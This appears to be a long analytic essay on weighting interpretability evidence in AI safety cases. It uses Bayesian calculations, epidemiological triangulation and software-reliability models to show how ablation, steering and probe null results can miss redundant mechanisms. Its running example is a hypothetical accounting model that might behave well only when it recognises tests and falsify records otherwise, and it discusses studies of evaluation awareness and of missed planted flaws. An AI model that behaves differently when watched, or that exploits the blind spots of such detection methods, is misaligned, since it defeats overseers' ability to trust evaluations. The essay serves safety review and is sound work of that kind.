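Medical statisticians often have to combine studies that are flawed in different ways. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) combines eight such studies of an injection that protects later babies of Rhesus-negative women from a blood disease. Only one was a randomised trial. Several compared treated women with women from earlier years, and many used a different dose from the one being considered in Britain.

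For each study, the team imagined an ideal version of the same research. Differences between the actual study and its ideal version were internal biases, such as poor record-keeping. Differences between the ideal version and the question in Britain were external biases, such as the wrong dose. The accounting company needs to consider both kinds. It faces an internal question about whether the suppression worked on the 1,000 simulated tasks, and external questions about whether those tasks resemble real accounts and whether it tested the same version of the model that it plans to use.

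Four assessors then estimated how far each bias could have moved each result. They gave a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the true value as not, because people judge moderate levels of certainty better than extreme ones. A simplified version of the correction for one study is

corrected estimate = reported estimate − expected bias

corrected variance = sampling variance + variance of the bias

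Allowing for uncertain bias reduces the weight of large studies the most. Suppose two studies have standard errors of 0.1 and 0.4. The usual inverse-variance weighting would give the first 16 times the weight of the second. If the bias in each is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the first should get only about 1.9 times the weight. Similarly, running an ablation on more prompts adds only limited weight, because it reduces the standard error but not the uncertainty about bias.

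In the conventional analysis, the injection reduced the odds of the problem to 0.28 times their level without it, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.46. After the corrections, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The estimate barely changed, but its variance (on a logarithmic scale) almost tripled. The injection still looked effective, so the weaknesses of the individual studies did not change the conclusion. Discounting the evidence in a safety case can therefore strengthen the case, by showing that its conclusion still holds after the discount.

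The method also handles evidence of doubtful relevance without a rule for excluding it. *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, which used the same approach, explains that an assessor who thinks studies of adults are irrelevant to children can give those studies a very wide range, which leaves them with effectively no weight. A reviewer could treat steering results from a much smaller model this way. Turner and colleagues add that assessors can and should judge a study's relevance before they see its results. Safety case reviewers would do well to do the same, because a reassuring result makes it tempting to judge the method generously.

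### From a miss rate to a probability

For a yes-or-no result, the calculation is simple. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous mechanism, and a developer's method has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 1,000 models like this one, the results would on average be:

| | Mechanism present | Mechanism absent |
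|---|---|---|
| Method finds something | 90 | 45 |
| Null result | 10 | 855 |

Of the 865 models with a null result, 10 have the mechanism, so the probability has fallen from 10% to 1.2%.

The general formula comes from comparing the two columns. A null result has a probability of 1 − sensitivity if the mechanism is present, and 1 − false-alarm rate if it is absent. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second:

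likelihood ratio of a null result = (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The reviewer multiplies the odds before the test by this ratio. Here the ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, and a probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9. The new odds are 0.105/9, or about 0.012, which again gives a probability of 1.2%. If a method raises the alarm equally often with and without the mechanism, the ratio is 1 and a null result carries no information.

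Now suppose the 90% came from planted mechanisms with no backups. If half of the dangerous mechanisms that might arise naturally are redundant, and the method finds only 30% of those, its real sensitivity is

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60

The likelihood ratio rises to 0.42, and the null result lowers the probability only to 4.5%. In the 1,000 models, the method now misses 40 mechanisms instead of 10. The redundant share makes a large difference:

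| Redundant share | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 84% | 0.17 | 1.8% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.42 | 4.5% |
| 90% | 36% | 0.67 | 7.0% |

The null result is evidence of absence in every row, but in the last one it has hardly changed the reviewer's opinion.

Prompts that never activate the mechanism weaken it further. Suppose the developer's prompts would activate only 70% of such mechanisms, and the method flags the other 30% no more often than it flags a harmless model. With half of the mechanisms redundant, sensitivity falls to

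0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435

and the probability after a null result is 6.2%. Correcting for redundancy alone gives 4.5%, and correcting for inactive prompts alone gives 4.0%. This is the problem that Wijesuriya and colleagues describe, since neither figure reveals the combined effect.

The accounting company could use the results from its own test models, where it missed planted flaws in six of 20 models and wrongly flagged three of 20 models without them. Dividing the miss rate (0.30) by the rate of correctly clearing unflawed models (0.85) gives 0.35, so a clean result would lower a 10% suspicion of a flaw to 3.8%. But the 95% interval for the miss rate ran from 12% to 54%, which would put the remaining suspicion anywhere from 1.5% to 6.6%. That range doesn't account for planted flaws being easier or harder to find than natural ones.

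The 10% starting point is also a judgement, and reviewers will disagree about it. With a sensitivity of 60%, the same null result lowers a starting estimate of 1% to 0.4%, and one of 50% to 30%. Developers would therefore do better to report the likelihood ratio rather than only a final probability, so that readers can apply it to their own starting point.

The formula also needs a rule for what counts as a null result. Anthropic's phrase "limited effects" is too vague, because a small rise could count as a finding or a null result. The developer should set the threshold before the experiment and use the same threshold to measure sensitivity. In genetics, *Z-scores outperform similar methods for analyzing CRISPR paralog synthetic lethality screens* reports more reproducible findings when researchers set thresholds from the gene pairs presumed not to interact. The equivalent for steering would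 be to set the threshold from the spread of effects produced by random directions of the same length.

### The discount depends on the claim

Evidence from the same method needs a large discount for one claim and a small one for another. The table compares a null result with a positive one, again starting from a probability of 10%. For a positive result, the likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate.

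| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Probability after a null result | Probability after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 60% | 5% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 90% | 30% | 1.6% | 25% |

The second row shows the effect of missed causes. They nearly quadruple the doubt that remains after a null result but barely weaken the evidence from a positive one. If ablating a head clearly changes how often a model refuses, researchers may still have missed other heads, but that is no reason to doubt that this one matters.

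The third row covers spurious effects, which can occur when a trained direction works through a dormant pathway or when steering disturbs the model in some general way. Here, the mechanism is more likely absent than present even after a positive result, while a null result is nearly as informative as in the first row. If the intervention damaged the model, it would be a mistake to find a null result more reassuring because the method often produces spurious effects, since damage can also lower the method's sensitivity.

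One experiment can need both a discount for invented effects and a discount for missed causes. In Anthropic's realism steering, the first applies to the increase in cooperation with misuse, and the second applies to the limited effects on deception. A reviewer who applied the same discount to both results would get at least one of them wrong. The claim about test validity depends mostly on the deception result.

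Completeness claims are the most vulnerable to missed causes, because the doubts about separate routes add up. Suppose a developer has identified 20 heads involved in refusal, and there are ten other possible routes, each with an independent 10% chance of existing. The chance that at least one exists is then 65%. If null results lower the chance for each route to 1.2%, the chance that at least one exists falls to 11%. If they lower it only to 4.5%, the chance is still 37%. A level of doubt that might be tolerable for a single mechanism can therefore be far too high for a claim that no other routes exist.

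### Repeating the same test

Suppose a developer repeats a suppression experiment five times with fresh prompts of the same kind and gets a null result each time. A backup that masked the mechanism in the first run will probably mask it in the other four, so any misses are unlikely to be independent. If they were independent, the reviewer could multiply the ratios. With a sensitivity of 60%, 0.42 to the fifth power is about 0.013, which would lower a 10% suspicion to 0.15%.

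The example can be split into these two kinds of miss. Suppose the method misses 10% of the mechanisms without backups by bad luck, and finds them all if the developer repeats the test often enough. Suppose also that 70% of the redundant mechanisms have a complete backup, so that the method never finds them. Since half of all mechanisms are redundant, 35% will escape however many times the developer runs the test. If false alarms also recur on the same models, the likelihood ratio can't fall below

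0.35 / 0.95 = 0.37

and the probability can't fall below 3.9%. A single test had already brought it to 4.5%, so even a thousand repetitions would add almost nothing.

The yeast experiments have the same limit. Dean and colleagues made at least three copies of each strain, which improved their measurements of growth. A hundred more copies of a strain with one gene deleted would have improved them further, but every copy would still have had the backup gene.

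Pooling several teams' results helps only partly if the teams share a method. Turner and colleagues describe a related statistical model in which adding more biased studies improves precision only up to a limit. Their correction treated the biases in different studies as independent. They thought that similar studies probably shared biases, and acknowledged that their discount was therefore too small. A reviewer should check whether five papers with the same null result used the same kind of ablation and similar prompts before counting them as five pieces of evidence. Adding a different method helps to the extent that it finds mechanisms the first one always misses.

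### Are the inputs just guesses?

A sceptic could object that nobody knows what share of dangerous mechanisms is redundant, so the calculation only makes a guess look precise. This objection has good support. Lash and colleagues write that experts' estimates of bias are unlikely to be reliably accurate, and that experts tend to be overconfident and swayed by what they want to be true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to assign probabilities to part of a safety case about cyberattacks and found this difficult. They proposed using language models in place of the experts, which would make the numbers easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate.

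The best reply is that a developer who applies no discount is also guessing. Treating "no effect" as "no mechanism" assumes a sensitivity of 100%. Using the 90% sensitivity from simple planted mechanisms assumes that no natural mechanism is harder to find. Turner and colleagues argue similarly that treating the evidence in a medical review as "perfect" is an even stronger judgement than estimating its biases. For language models, treating the evidence as perfect also conflicts with findings about backups and counterweights.

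This reply shows that a reviewer can't avoid making a judgement, but it doesn't justify any particular number. When the inputs are this uncertain, the range is more informative than the central figure. If the redundant share could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the null result reduces a 10% suspicion by between 30% and 82%. If a developer finds that range too wide to support a decision, the next experiment should measure redundancy. Barrett and colleagues similarly found that producing estimates can improve a safety case, even when the estimates are hard to defend.

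A reviewer can also work backwards from the decision. If the safety case needs the probability to be below 5% and the other numbers stay the same, the null result is enough only if the redundant share is below 58%. It is easier to argue about whether the share could plausibly exceed 58% than to agree on its exact value. Lash and colleagues say this kind of calculation is useful when one error dominates, but they warn that knowing the break-even point can distort people's views of what is plausible. The reviewer should therefore write down a plausible range for the redundant share before calculating the break-even point.

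Uncertainty about sensitivity doesn't by itself weaken a single null result. If the reviewer considers every redundant share from 10% to 90% equally likely, the average share is 50%, the average sensitivity is 60%, and the probability after a null result is again 4.5%. But the inputs may be related, and Lash and colleagues warn that ignoring such relationships can make a correction more misleading than the original result. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of mechanisms are redundant and the method finds half of those, or that 80% are redundant and it finds a tenth. The redundant share still averages 50% and the proportion of redundant mechanisms found still averages 30%, but average sensitivity falls to 54% and the probability after a null result rises to 5.1%.

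Even rough numbers like these can show when a safety case needs stronger evidence than an experiment can provide. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a small argument with seven parts requires about 99.3% confidence in each part, if the parts are independent and all are necessary. For a null result to lower a 10% suspicion below 0.7%, the method would need a sensitivity of about 94% at the same false-alarm rate. If half of the mechanisms are redundant and the method finds 90% of the others, it would have to find about 98% of the redundant ones.

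## Combining methods that fail in different ways

Making a single intervention find 98% of redundant mechanisms would be very hard, because a backup that hides a mechanism once will hide it again on the next run. Adding a second method that finds what the first one misses is more promising. But two methods with different names can have the same blind spot, and then the second adds much less than it seems to.

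### Triangulation in epidemiology

Epidemiologists use triangulation, a term borrowed from surveying, to answer causal questions that no single study can settle. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) define it as combining approaches whose main sources of bias are different and, as far as anyone can tell, unrelated. The approaches have to address the same causal question, and researchers should state the main biases of each and, where possible, their direction. Triangulation works best if some of the biases act in opposite directions, since opposite errors are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer.

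Research on alcohol and stroke is a good example. Many studies had found that moderate drinkers have fewer strokes than people who don't drink at all. Alcohol may protect them, or people in poor health may give up drinking. Millwood, Walters and colleagues (2019), in *Conventional and genetic evidence on alcohol and vascular disease aetiology*, compared two approaches in a study of 512,715 Chinese adults followed for about ten years. One was to ask men how much they drank. As in earlier studies, those who reported about 100 g of alcohol a week, or one to two drinks a day, had a lower risk of stroke than either non-drinkers or heavier drinkers.

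The second approach used two genetic variants, common in East Asia, that change how the body breaks down alcohol and lead carriers to drink less. People have these variants from conception, so later illness can't change them. Men's average alcohol intake ranged from 4 to 256 g a week depending on their variants and where they lived. Within each area, the risk of stroke rose steadily with the intake predicted from their genes. An extra 280 g a week, or about four drinks a day, raised the risk of stroke from a blocked artery by 27% and from bleeding in the brain by 58%.

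This approach has its own weakness, which is that the variants might affect stroke risk in some way unrelated to drinking. If they did, the effect should also have appeared in women, only 2% of whom drank in most weeks, compared with 33% of men. No such effect appeared, so moderate drinking probably doesn't protect against stroke. For heart attacks, the genetic evidence showed no clear effect in either direction.

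Reviewers of absence claims, by contrast, have to judge whether a null result is real. Lawlor and colleagues discuss a similar case. Breastfed children tend to be slimmer later on, but a trial that encouraged breastfeeding among 17,046 mothers in Belarus found no effect on children's body mass index at age six or eleven. The most likely source of bias in the trial was that the programme might also have taught mothers other healthy habits. That would have made the children slimmer, so it can't explain the null result.

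Ablation usually errs towards finding no effect, so that bias could explain a null result. A direction trained to have the largest possible effect usually errs towards exaggerating it. If such a direction also changes nothing, exaggeration can't explain the null result.

### Choosing the methods in advance

Not every set of methods counts as triangulation. Lawlor and colleagues exclude the use of several statistical techniques to correct the same epidemiological data, because an unmeasured difference between the groups being compared would distort all the results. Even different study designs can share a bias. To find out whether cholesterol causes heart disease, researchers can run a trial of statins or study people with variants in the gene for the enzyme that statins block. If blocking this enzyme also affects the heart in some other way, researchers will wrongly attribute that effect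 to cholesterol in both studies.

Developers also have to choose their methods before they see the results. Hammerton and Munafò argue in *Causal inference with observational data* (2021) that triangulation should be planned in advance, so that researchers can't select the evidence that supports their conclusion. Suppose a model has a dangerous mechanism and a developer tries six methods, each of which independently misses it 40% of the time. The chance that three methods chosen in advance all miss it is 6%. But the chance that at least three of the six miss it is 46%, and a developer who reported only those three could appear to have strong evidence that the mechanism is absent.

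Treur, Lukas and colleagues (2024), in *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions*, recommend publicly registering a plan that gives the precise question each method addresses, its main biases, and the results to expect both if the effect is real and if it isn't. The accounting company's plan might include these predictions:

| Experiment | If good conduct depends on recognising tests | If it doesn't |
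|---|---|---|
| Suppress recognition of the format | More falsified records, unless the content also reveals the test | No change |
| Disguise the tests as real accounts | More falsified records, if the disguise works | No change |
| Suppress recognition of the format and count arithmetic mistakes | No change | No change |

The last row is a negative control, an experiment that should find nothing in either case. If arithmetic mistakes increase, the suppression has probably damaged the model. Hammerton and Munafò give the example of smoking, which is associated as strongly with homicide as with suicide. Smoking could plausibly cause suicide but not homicide, so the association with homicide casts doubt on a causal interpretation of the association with suicide.

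### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers learned in the 1980s that programs written by separate teams can still fail on the same inputs. Some had hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. If two programs each failed on one input in 1,000 and their failures were independent, both would fail on only one input in a million.

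In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence system, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. The average failure rate was only about 0.07%, and six versions never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

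Eckhardt and Lee had explained a year earlier why this should happen even if the programmers never talk to each other. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985), they gave each input a difficulty, θ, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. For two versions written independently,

probability that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

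The first term is what we would expect if the failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one version's failure suggests that the input was hard, which makes the other more likely to have failed too.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* to teams that use different development methods, so that an input can be hard for one team and easy for the other:

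probability that both fail = average θ₁ × average θ₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

If the inputs that defeat one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance between their failures is negative, and the two methods will fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

### Calculating a joint miss rate

The same formulas work for interpretability if mechanisms replace inputs and misses replace failures. Suppose that redundant and non-redundant mechanisms are equally common, and three methods have these invented miss rates:

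| Method | Non-redundant mechanisms missed | Redundant mechanisms missed | All mechanisms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| B | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 40% |

All three look equally good overall. If misses were independent, any two would jointly miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

Suppose there are 100 mechanisms of each kind, and that misses are independent within each kind. A and B both miss one non-redundant mechanism (10% of 10%) and 49 redundant ones (70% of 70%), which is 50 out of 200, or 25%. A and C both miss five non-redundant mechanisms and 21 redundant ones, which is 26 out of 200, or 13%. The formulas give the same joint miss rates. The variance for A and B is 0.09, so their rate is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The covariance for A and C is −0.03, so their rate is 0.16 − 0.03 = 0.13.

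The next table starts from a 10% suspicion that a mechanism is present and assumes that each method has an independent 5% false-alarm rate.

| Null results from | Joint miss rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the mechanism is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40% | 0.42 | 4.5% |
| A and B, wrongly treated as independent | 16% | 0.18 | 1.9% |
| A and B | 25% | 0.28 | 3.0% |
| A and C | 13% | 0.14 | 1.6% |

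A reviewer who multiplied the overall miss rates of A and B would underestimate the remaining doubt by about a third. Even if C had been slightly worse overall, it would still have been a better method to combine with A than B is. Adding a second method also increases false alarms, giving a harmless model nearly a 10% chance of triggering at least one of the two.

Redundancy isn't the only thing that methods can have in common. Suppose A and C use the same prompts, and those prompts never activate 30% of the mechanisms. Both methods then treat a model with one of those mechanisms just as they would treat a harmless one, and the joint miss rate rises to

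0.7 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.36

The remaining suspicion is now 4.3% instead of 1.6%. Most of the benefit of pairing A with C has gone.

The developer could add B as a third method on the same prompts, but a null result from B would lower the suspicion only to 3.9%. Suppose the developer instead searched the training data with a method that misses 60% of mechanisms of every kind but doesn't depend on the prompts. With the same false-alarm rate, a null result would lower the suspicion to 2.7%. So a method with a fairly high overall miss rate can be the better addition if it fails for different reasons.

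### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

These calculations assume known error rates. In practice, a reviewer is also unsure whether each method works at all, and a second result can change their opinion of both the method and the model. Philosophers who have studied this situation found exceptions to the variety-of-evidence thesis, which says that varied evidence is always better, other things being equal.

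Bovens and Hartmann produced the first counterexamples of this kind in 2002. *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) describes their model, in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose an unreliable source supports a hypothesis 10% of the time, whether or not it is true. A reviewer starts with a 50% belief in the hypothesis and thinks each source has a 20% chance of being reliable. One supportive report raises the reviewer's belief to 78%. A second report raises it to 92% if it comes from an independent source, but to 96% if it comes from the same source. An unreliable source would rarely support the hypothesis twice by chance, so the repetition suggests that this source is reliable.

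Claveau (2013) objected to the idea that unreliable sources answer at random. A broken thermometer tends to give the same wrong reading every time. If an unreliable source has a fixed bias instead, the numbers change:

| How an unreliable source behaves | After one supportive report | After a second from the same source | After a second from an independent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 78% | 96% | 92% |
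| Always gives the same answer | 78% | 78% | 92% |

Claveau's version usually describes interventions better, because an intervention that misses something once tends to miss it again. The random version may fit an AI agent that investigates a model on a limited budget and happens to follow a false lead, so repeating that kind of investigation is worthwhile.

Claveau later found that when sources are only partly independent, making them slightly more independent can weaken the support for a hypothesis, though only if the sources are at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Landes showed that Claveau's measure of partial independence was inconsistent and that these counterexamples disappear with a simpler measure. But Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, found other counterexamples when they allowed reliable sources to make occasional mistakes.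 Landes and Destercke (2025), in *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities*, report that the variety of evidence thesis also fails for reviewers who give ranges instead of exact probabilities.

*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, gives the example most relevant to safety cases. A source with a 75% chance of being reliable reports on two different consequences of a hypothesis. Each consequence occurs only a third of the time if the hypothesis is true, and almost never if it is false. The first supportive report raises belief in the hypothesis from 50% to 79%, but the second lowers it to 67%. This is because both consequences are unlikely to occur even if the hypothesis is true, so a source biased towards saying yes becomes a better explanation for the two reports.

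A developer's results can be too good in the same way. Suppose a harmless model goes through 100 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. Working checks would raise at least one alarm more than 99% of the time. If the developer reports no alarms, a reviewer who initially saw a 2% chance that the software running the checks was broken should now put that chance at about 78%. A few explained false alarms would be more reassuring than a perfect record.

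Littlewood and Wright found something similar in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007). They modelled a safety argument with two "legs", one based on testing and the other on a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. In one fairly plausible example, adding the second leg reduced the remaining doubt to a third. In others, adding a second leg that fully supported the claim lowered confidence in it. They took no position on how often this would happen with real systems.

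These results are a reason to examine how the methods might fail, but not to prefer a single method. In Claveau and Grenier's model, testing a second consequence was worse than retesting the first in 28% of the possible cases when the reports came from one source, and in 18% when they came from independent sources. Independent sources were always better than a shared one. Heesen, Bright and Zucker give a more practical defence of variety in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*. They discuss the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who used several methods at once because he didn't know which to trust, and they use voting theory to defend this approach against purists who would choose one method and stick to it. Most reviewers of interpretability evidence don't know which method to trust either.

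### What interpretability methods have in common

The table compares seven methods that a developer might combine. Natural language autoencoders are the tools that describe activations in words.

| Method | What it relies on | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Prompts that activate the mechanism, and no substitute for the component | Redundant mechanisms |
| Steering | A direction that represents the right thing, and prompts on which a change would be visible | Mechanisms that use other directions |
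| Probe | Labelled examples of the thing it is looking for | Information unlike the examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features that include the relevant information, with accurate labels | Information that the features lose or the labels misdescribe |
| Natural language autoencoder | A description that mentions the relevant information | Information that the description leaves out |
| Behavioural test | A situation in which the model visibly misbehaves | Behaviour that the model shows only outside tests |
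| Training-data review | Complete records, and a search for the right kind of example | Dispositions with no obvious source in the data |

Ablation and noising are nearly the same method, since both miss a component's role when another component takes over for it. Denoising is a better method to combine with either one, but it still needs prompts on which the behaviour differs.

**Probes and steering** can fail in the same way, even though one reads an activation and the other changes it, because researchers often derive both from the same examples. If those examples distinguish the format of a test from ordinary conversation, the probe will detect format and the steering will suppress it. Agreement between the two is then no evidence that either involves the model recognizing that it is being tested. A developer can remove this weakness with fairly little work by building the probe and the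 steering direction from different kinds of prompt.

Both kinds of autoencoder are trained to reconstruct activations. Information that makes up a tiny part of an activation contributes little to the reconstruction error, so both may fail to capture it even if it has a large effect on behaviour. A trigger that appears in one prompt in a million might be one example. We therefore can't assume that the two methods miss such information independently.

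Probes and ablation are a much better combination. Redundancy makes a mechanism harder to detect by ablation, but it gives a probe more places to find the information. Probes can also give false positives when a model contains information it never uses, an error that ablation doesn't share.

Behavioural tests still work when a mechanism is redundant, because a model with two routes to falsifying records will falsify them just as visibly as a model with one. They fail when a model behaves well because it recognises the test. Internal methods can help with that, but developers usually run both kinds of method on the same simulated tasks, so a mechanism that none of those tasks activates could escape both.

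**Training-data review** is the only method in the table that needs neither prompts nor activations. Anthropic's training monitor flagged the data behind the planted flaw that Anthropic's audit had missed. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the researchers had planted the flaw through the data. A disposition that emerged from thousands of individually harmless examples would be much harder to spot.

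Methods can also share the final step of deciding what counts as bad behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests in several framings and scored the same responses in two ways. Framing had a significant effect in one of 140 comparisons when responses were scored by searching for key phrases, and in 21 when a language model judged them. When prompts stressed that the situation was real, compliance fell by an average of 5.8 percentage points under the judge's scoring, compared with less than one point under the key-phrase scoring. A developer who used key phrases to score a behavioural test, an ablation and a steering experiment could miss the same change in all three.

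### Comparing methods on test recognition

Two studies from 2026 used several methods to study whether models recognise tests. Heidari and colleagues compared a probe's score with a judge's rating, from 0 to 3, of how clearly the model wrote about being tested. The correlation was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them a random direction did at least as well as the probe. Yet in the four models they steered, adding the probe's direction raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

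The weak correlation doesn't show that the probe failed. In Qwen3-32B, the model with the highest correlation, only about 5% of responses received a rating above zero, so even a probe that ranked all of those responses above all the others would have a correlation of about 0.39. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The weak correlation does mean, however, that a developer can't use a lack of written suspicion to confirm a reassuring probe score.

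Steering doesn't confirm the probe either, since Heidari and colleagues used the same direction for both, and the models may not normally use that direction to recognise tests. At high steering strengths, Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing, so some settings were disrupting the model.

Nayan and colleagues found a sharper conflict between what models report and what probes detect. When they rewrote prompts to disguise which were tests, some models could no longer tell the difference when asked, but probes still separated the two kinds almost perfectly (above 0.98, where 0.5 is chance). Steering changed the models' behaviour on three tasks, but steering along random directions did not. The models may still have had the information but been unable to report it, or the probes may have detected something else that the rewriting left in place. The random controls make it less likely that steering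 just disrupted the models, but they don't show what the steered direction represents.

The only strong relationship across models in that study was between two behavioural measures. Models that were better at identifying tests changed their safety behaviour less when the framing changed (correlation −0.79). That is mildly reassuring for those models, but a developer can't infer from it that a model which recognises tests will behave the same way in tests as outside them.

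Neither study provides a joint miss rate, because neither planted a mechanism and counted which methods found it. The auditing exercises described earlier come closer. In AuditBench, for example, the best tool depended heavily on the planted behaviour, which suggests that some combinations would do much better than others. To measure this, developers should publish a table showing how each method performed on each planted mechanism, not just each method's average. From the averages alone, a reviewer can't distinguish the 25% case from the 13% case.

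### When methods disagree

A disagreement between methods doesn't necessarily mean that one is wrong. Genetic studies suggest that lowering blood pressure by 10 mmHg halves the risk of heart disease, while drug trials find a reduction of only about 20%, according to *Association between systolic blood pressure and low-density lipoprotein cholesterol*. Lawlor and colleagues checked whether bias could explain a gap of this kind. In the analyses they compared, bias should have made the trials' effect look too large, but the trials found the smaller effect. Duration is a better explanation, because genes lower a person's blood pressure for life, while the trials lasted less than five years on average. The effects of steering a model for one reply and throughout a 200-step task could differ for the same reason.

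Averaging such results would hide the explanation. Lawlor and colleagues advise against simply pooling estimates from approaches with known, different biases, and *The role of estimation in Mendelian randomization* argues that genetic studies should mainly raise or lower researchers' confidence that something is a cause, not predict the size of its effect. Counting how many results fall on each side is no better, because a single backup component could explain any number of null results from ablation.

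The most useful response is an experiment that separates the possible explanations. These are the conflicts a reviewer is most likely to encounter:

| Conflict | Possible explanations | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds test recognition, but ablation has no effect | The model doesn't use the information, or it has a substitute | Probe again after the ablation, then ablate everything the probe finds |
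| Steering has an effect, but ablation doesn't | Steering uses a route that the model normally doesn't, or ablation missed a redundant cause | Patch the whole activation, and denoise |
| Internal methods find a problem, but behavioural tests don't | A false alarm, or a test that never triggers the behaviour | Use the internal finding to design new prompts |
| Behavioural tests find a problem, but internal methods don't | The internal methods missed it | Treat the behaviour as real and reduce the estimated sensitivity of those methods |

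Treur and colleagues allow a developer to explain away a conflict if the explanation is convincing and the plan anticipated it. An explanation offered only after an unwelcome result deserves more suspicion, since almost any alarm can be blamed on a badly trained probe.

Sometimes no follow-up experiment is possible, and the reviewer has to decide while the methods still disagree. Suppose method A finds nothing and method C raises an alarm. With the error rates used above, this happens 27% of the time if the mechanism is present and 4.75% of the time if it is absent, so a 10% suspicion rises to 39%. A's null result reduces the concern but doesn't cancel it, because A often misses redundant mechanisms and C usually finds them. If the mechanism is present, it is about 91% likely to be redundant, so the developer knows where to look. But if C raises false alarms on 30% of harmless models instead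 of 5%, the same results leave the suspicion almost unchanged, at 9.5%.

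## Writing the discount into the safety case and deciding what it can carry

A discount helps only if the people deciding about a model can see it. In Anthropic's April report, the overall assessment omitted the main caveat about realism steering. One way to prevent this is to attach each doubt to the claim it weakens, so that nobody can use the claim without addressing the doubt.

### Recording a doubt as a defeater

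Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and checking safety cases, developed mainly for conventional systems such as aircraft controls. According to its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), developers should explain in plain language why a system is safe and search systematically for reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (2024), Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby let anyone developing or assessing a case attach a defeater to any claim, piece of evidence or step in the argument. A defeater can start as a vague suspicion that something is missing, which investigation then makes more specific.

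A refuted defeater stays in the file as a comment for later readers. If the investigation confirms the defeater, the developer has to change the argument, and perhaps the system, or accept the flaw as a residual doubt if it is small enough. Until one of these happens, the challenged claim counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. Barrett and colleagues therefore treat a safety case as incomplete while any defeater is still open, which is much stricter than listing limitations at the end of a report.

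Assurance 2.0 also separates what an experiment measured from what the developer wants to conclude. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with American warplanes in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting armour where there were no holes, rather than on the fuselage, because the count left out planes that hadn't returned, and many of those had probably been hit in the engine.

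Suppose an intervention shows that suppressing a direction changed nothing. The more useful claim, that the model lacks the mechanism being tested for, requires an extra premise, which Assurance 2.0 calls a side-claim. Here the side-claim is that the experiment would have shown an effect if the mechanism existed. The method's sensitivity is evidence for that premise, and most of the errors described in earlier sections are defeaters of it.

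Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several ways to score how strongly evidence E supports a claim C. Two of them are

Keynes's measure = log [P(C given E) / P(C)]

Good's measure = log [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)]

For an absence claim, Good's measure is the logarithm of the inverse of the earlier likelihood ratio. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a null result favours absence by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5 to 1. If the reviewer assumes that half of the mechanisms are redundant, this falls to 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4 to 1.

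The choice of measure affects how visible the discount is. Suppose a reviewer is already 90% confident that the mechanism is absent. The discount lowers Keynes's measure, in base-10 logarithms, from 0.041 to 0.026. Both values are tiny because a belief of 90% has little room to rise. Good's measure falls from 0.98 to 0.38, which is much harder to overlook.

### One claim written out

Suppose the accounting company has improved its method since the trial on 40 models. It now suppresses the format and content directions together, and it has tested this on 200 new models. The entry in its safety case might look like this:

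| Part of the entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Useful claim | The model's good conduct in the simulated accounts does not depend on recognising them as tests |
| Measured claim | The model falsified four records in 1,000 tasks before the suppression and four after it |
| Side-claim | If good conduct depended on recognising tests, the count would have risen above a threshold that we set in advance |
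| Evidence for the side-claim | We found 90 of 100 planted mechanisms and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 decoys |
| Weight before the discount | 9.5 to 1 in favour of the useful claim |
| Defeater | The suppression missed a redundant cause, since none of the planted mechanisms had a backup |
| Answer | We planted 100 more mechanisms, each with a backup, and found 30 |
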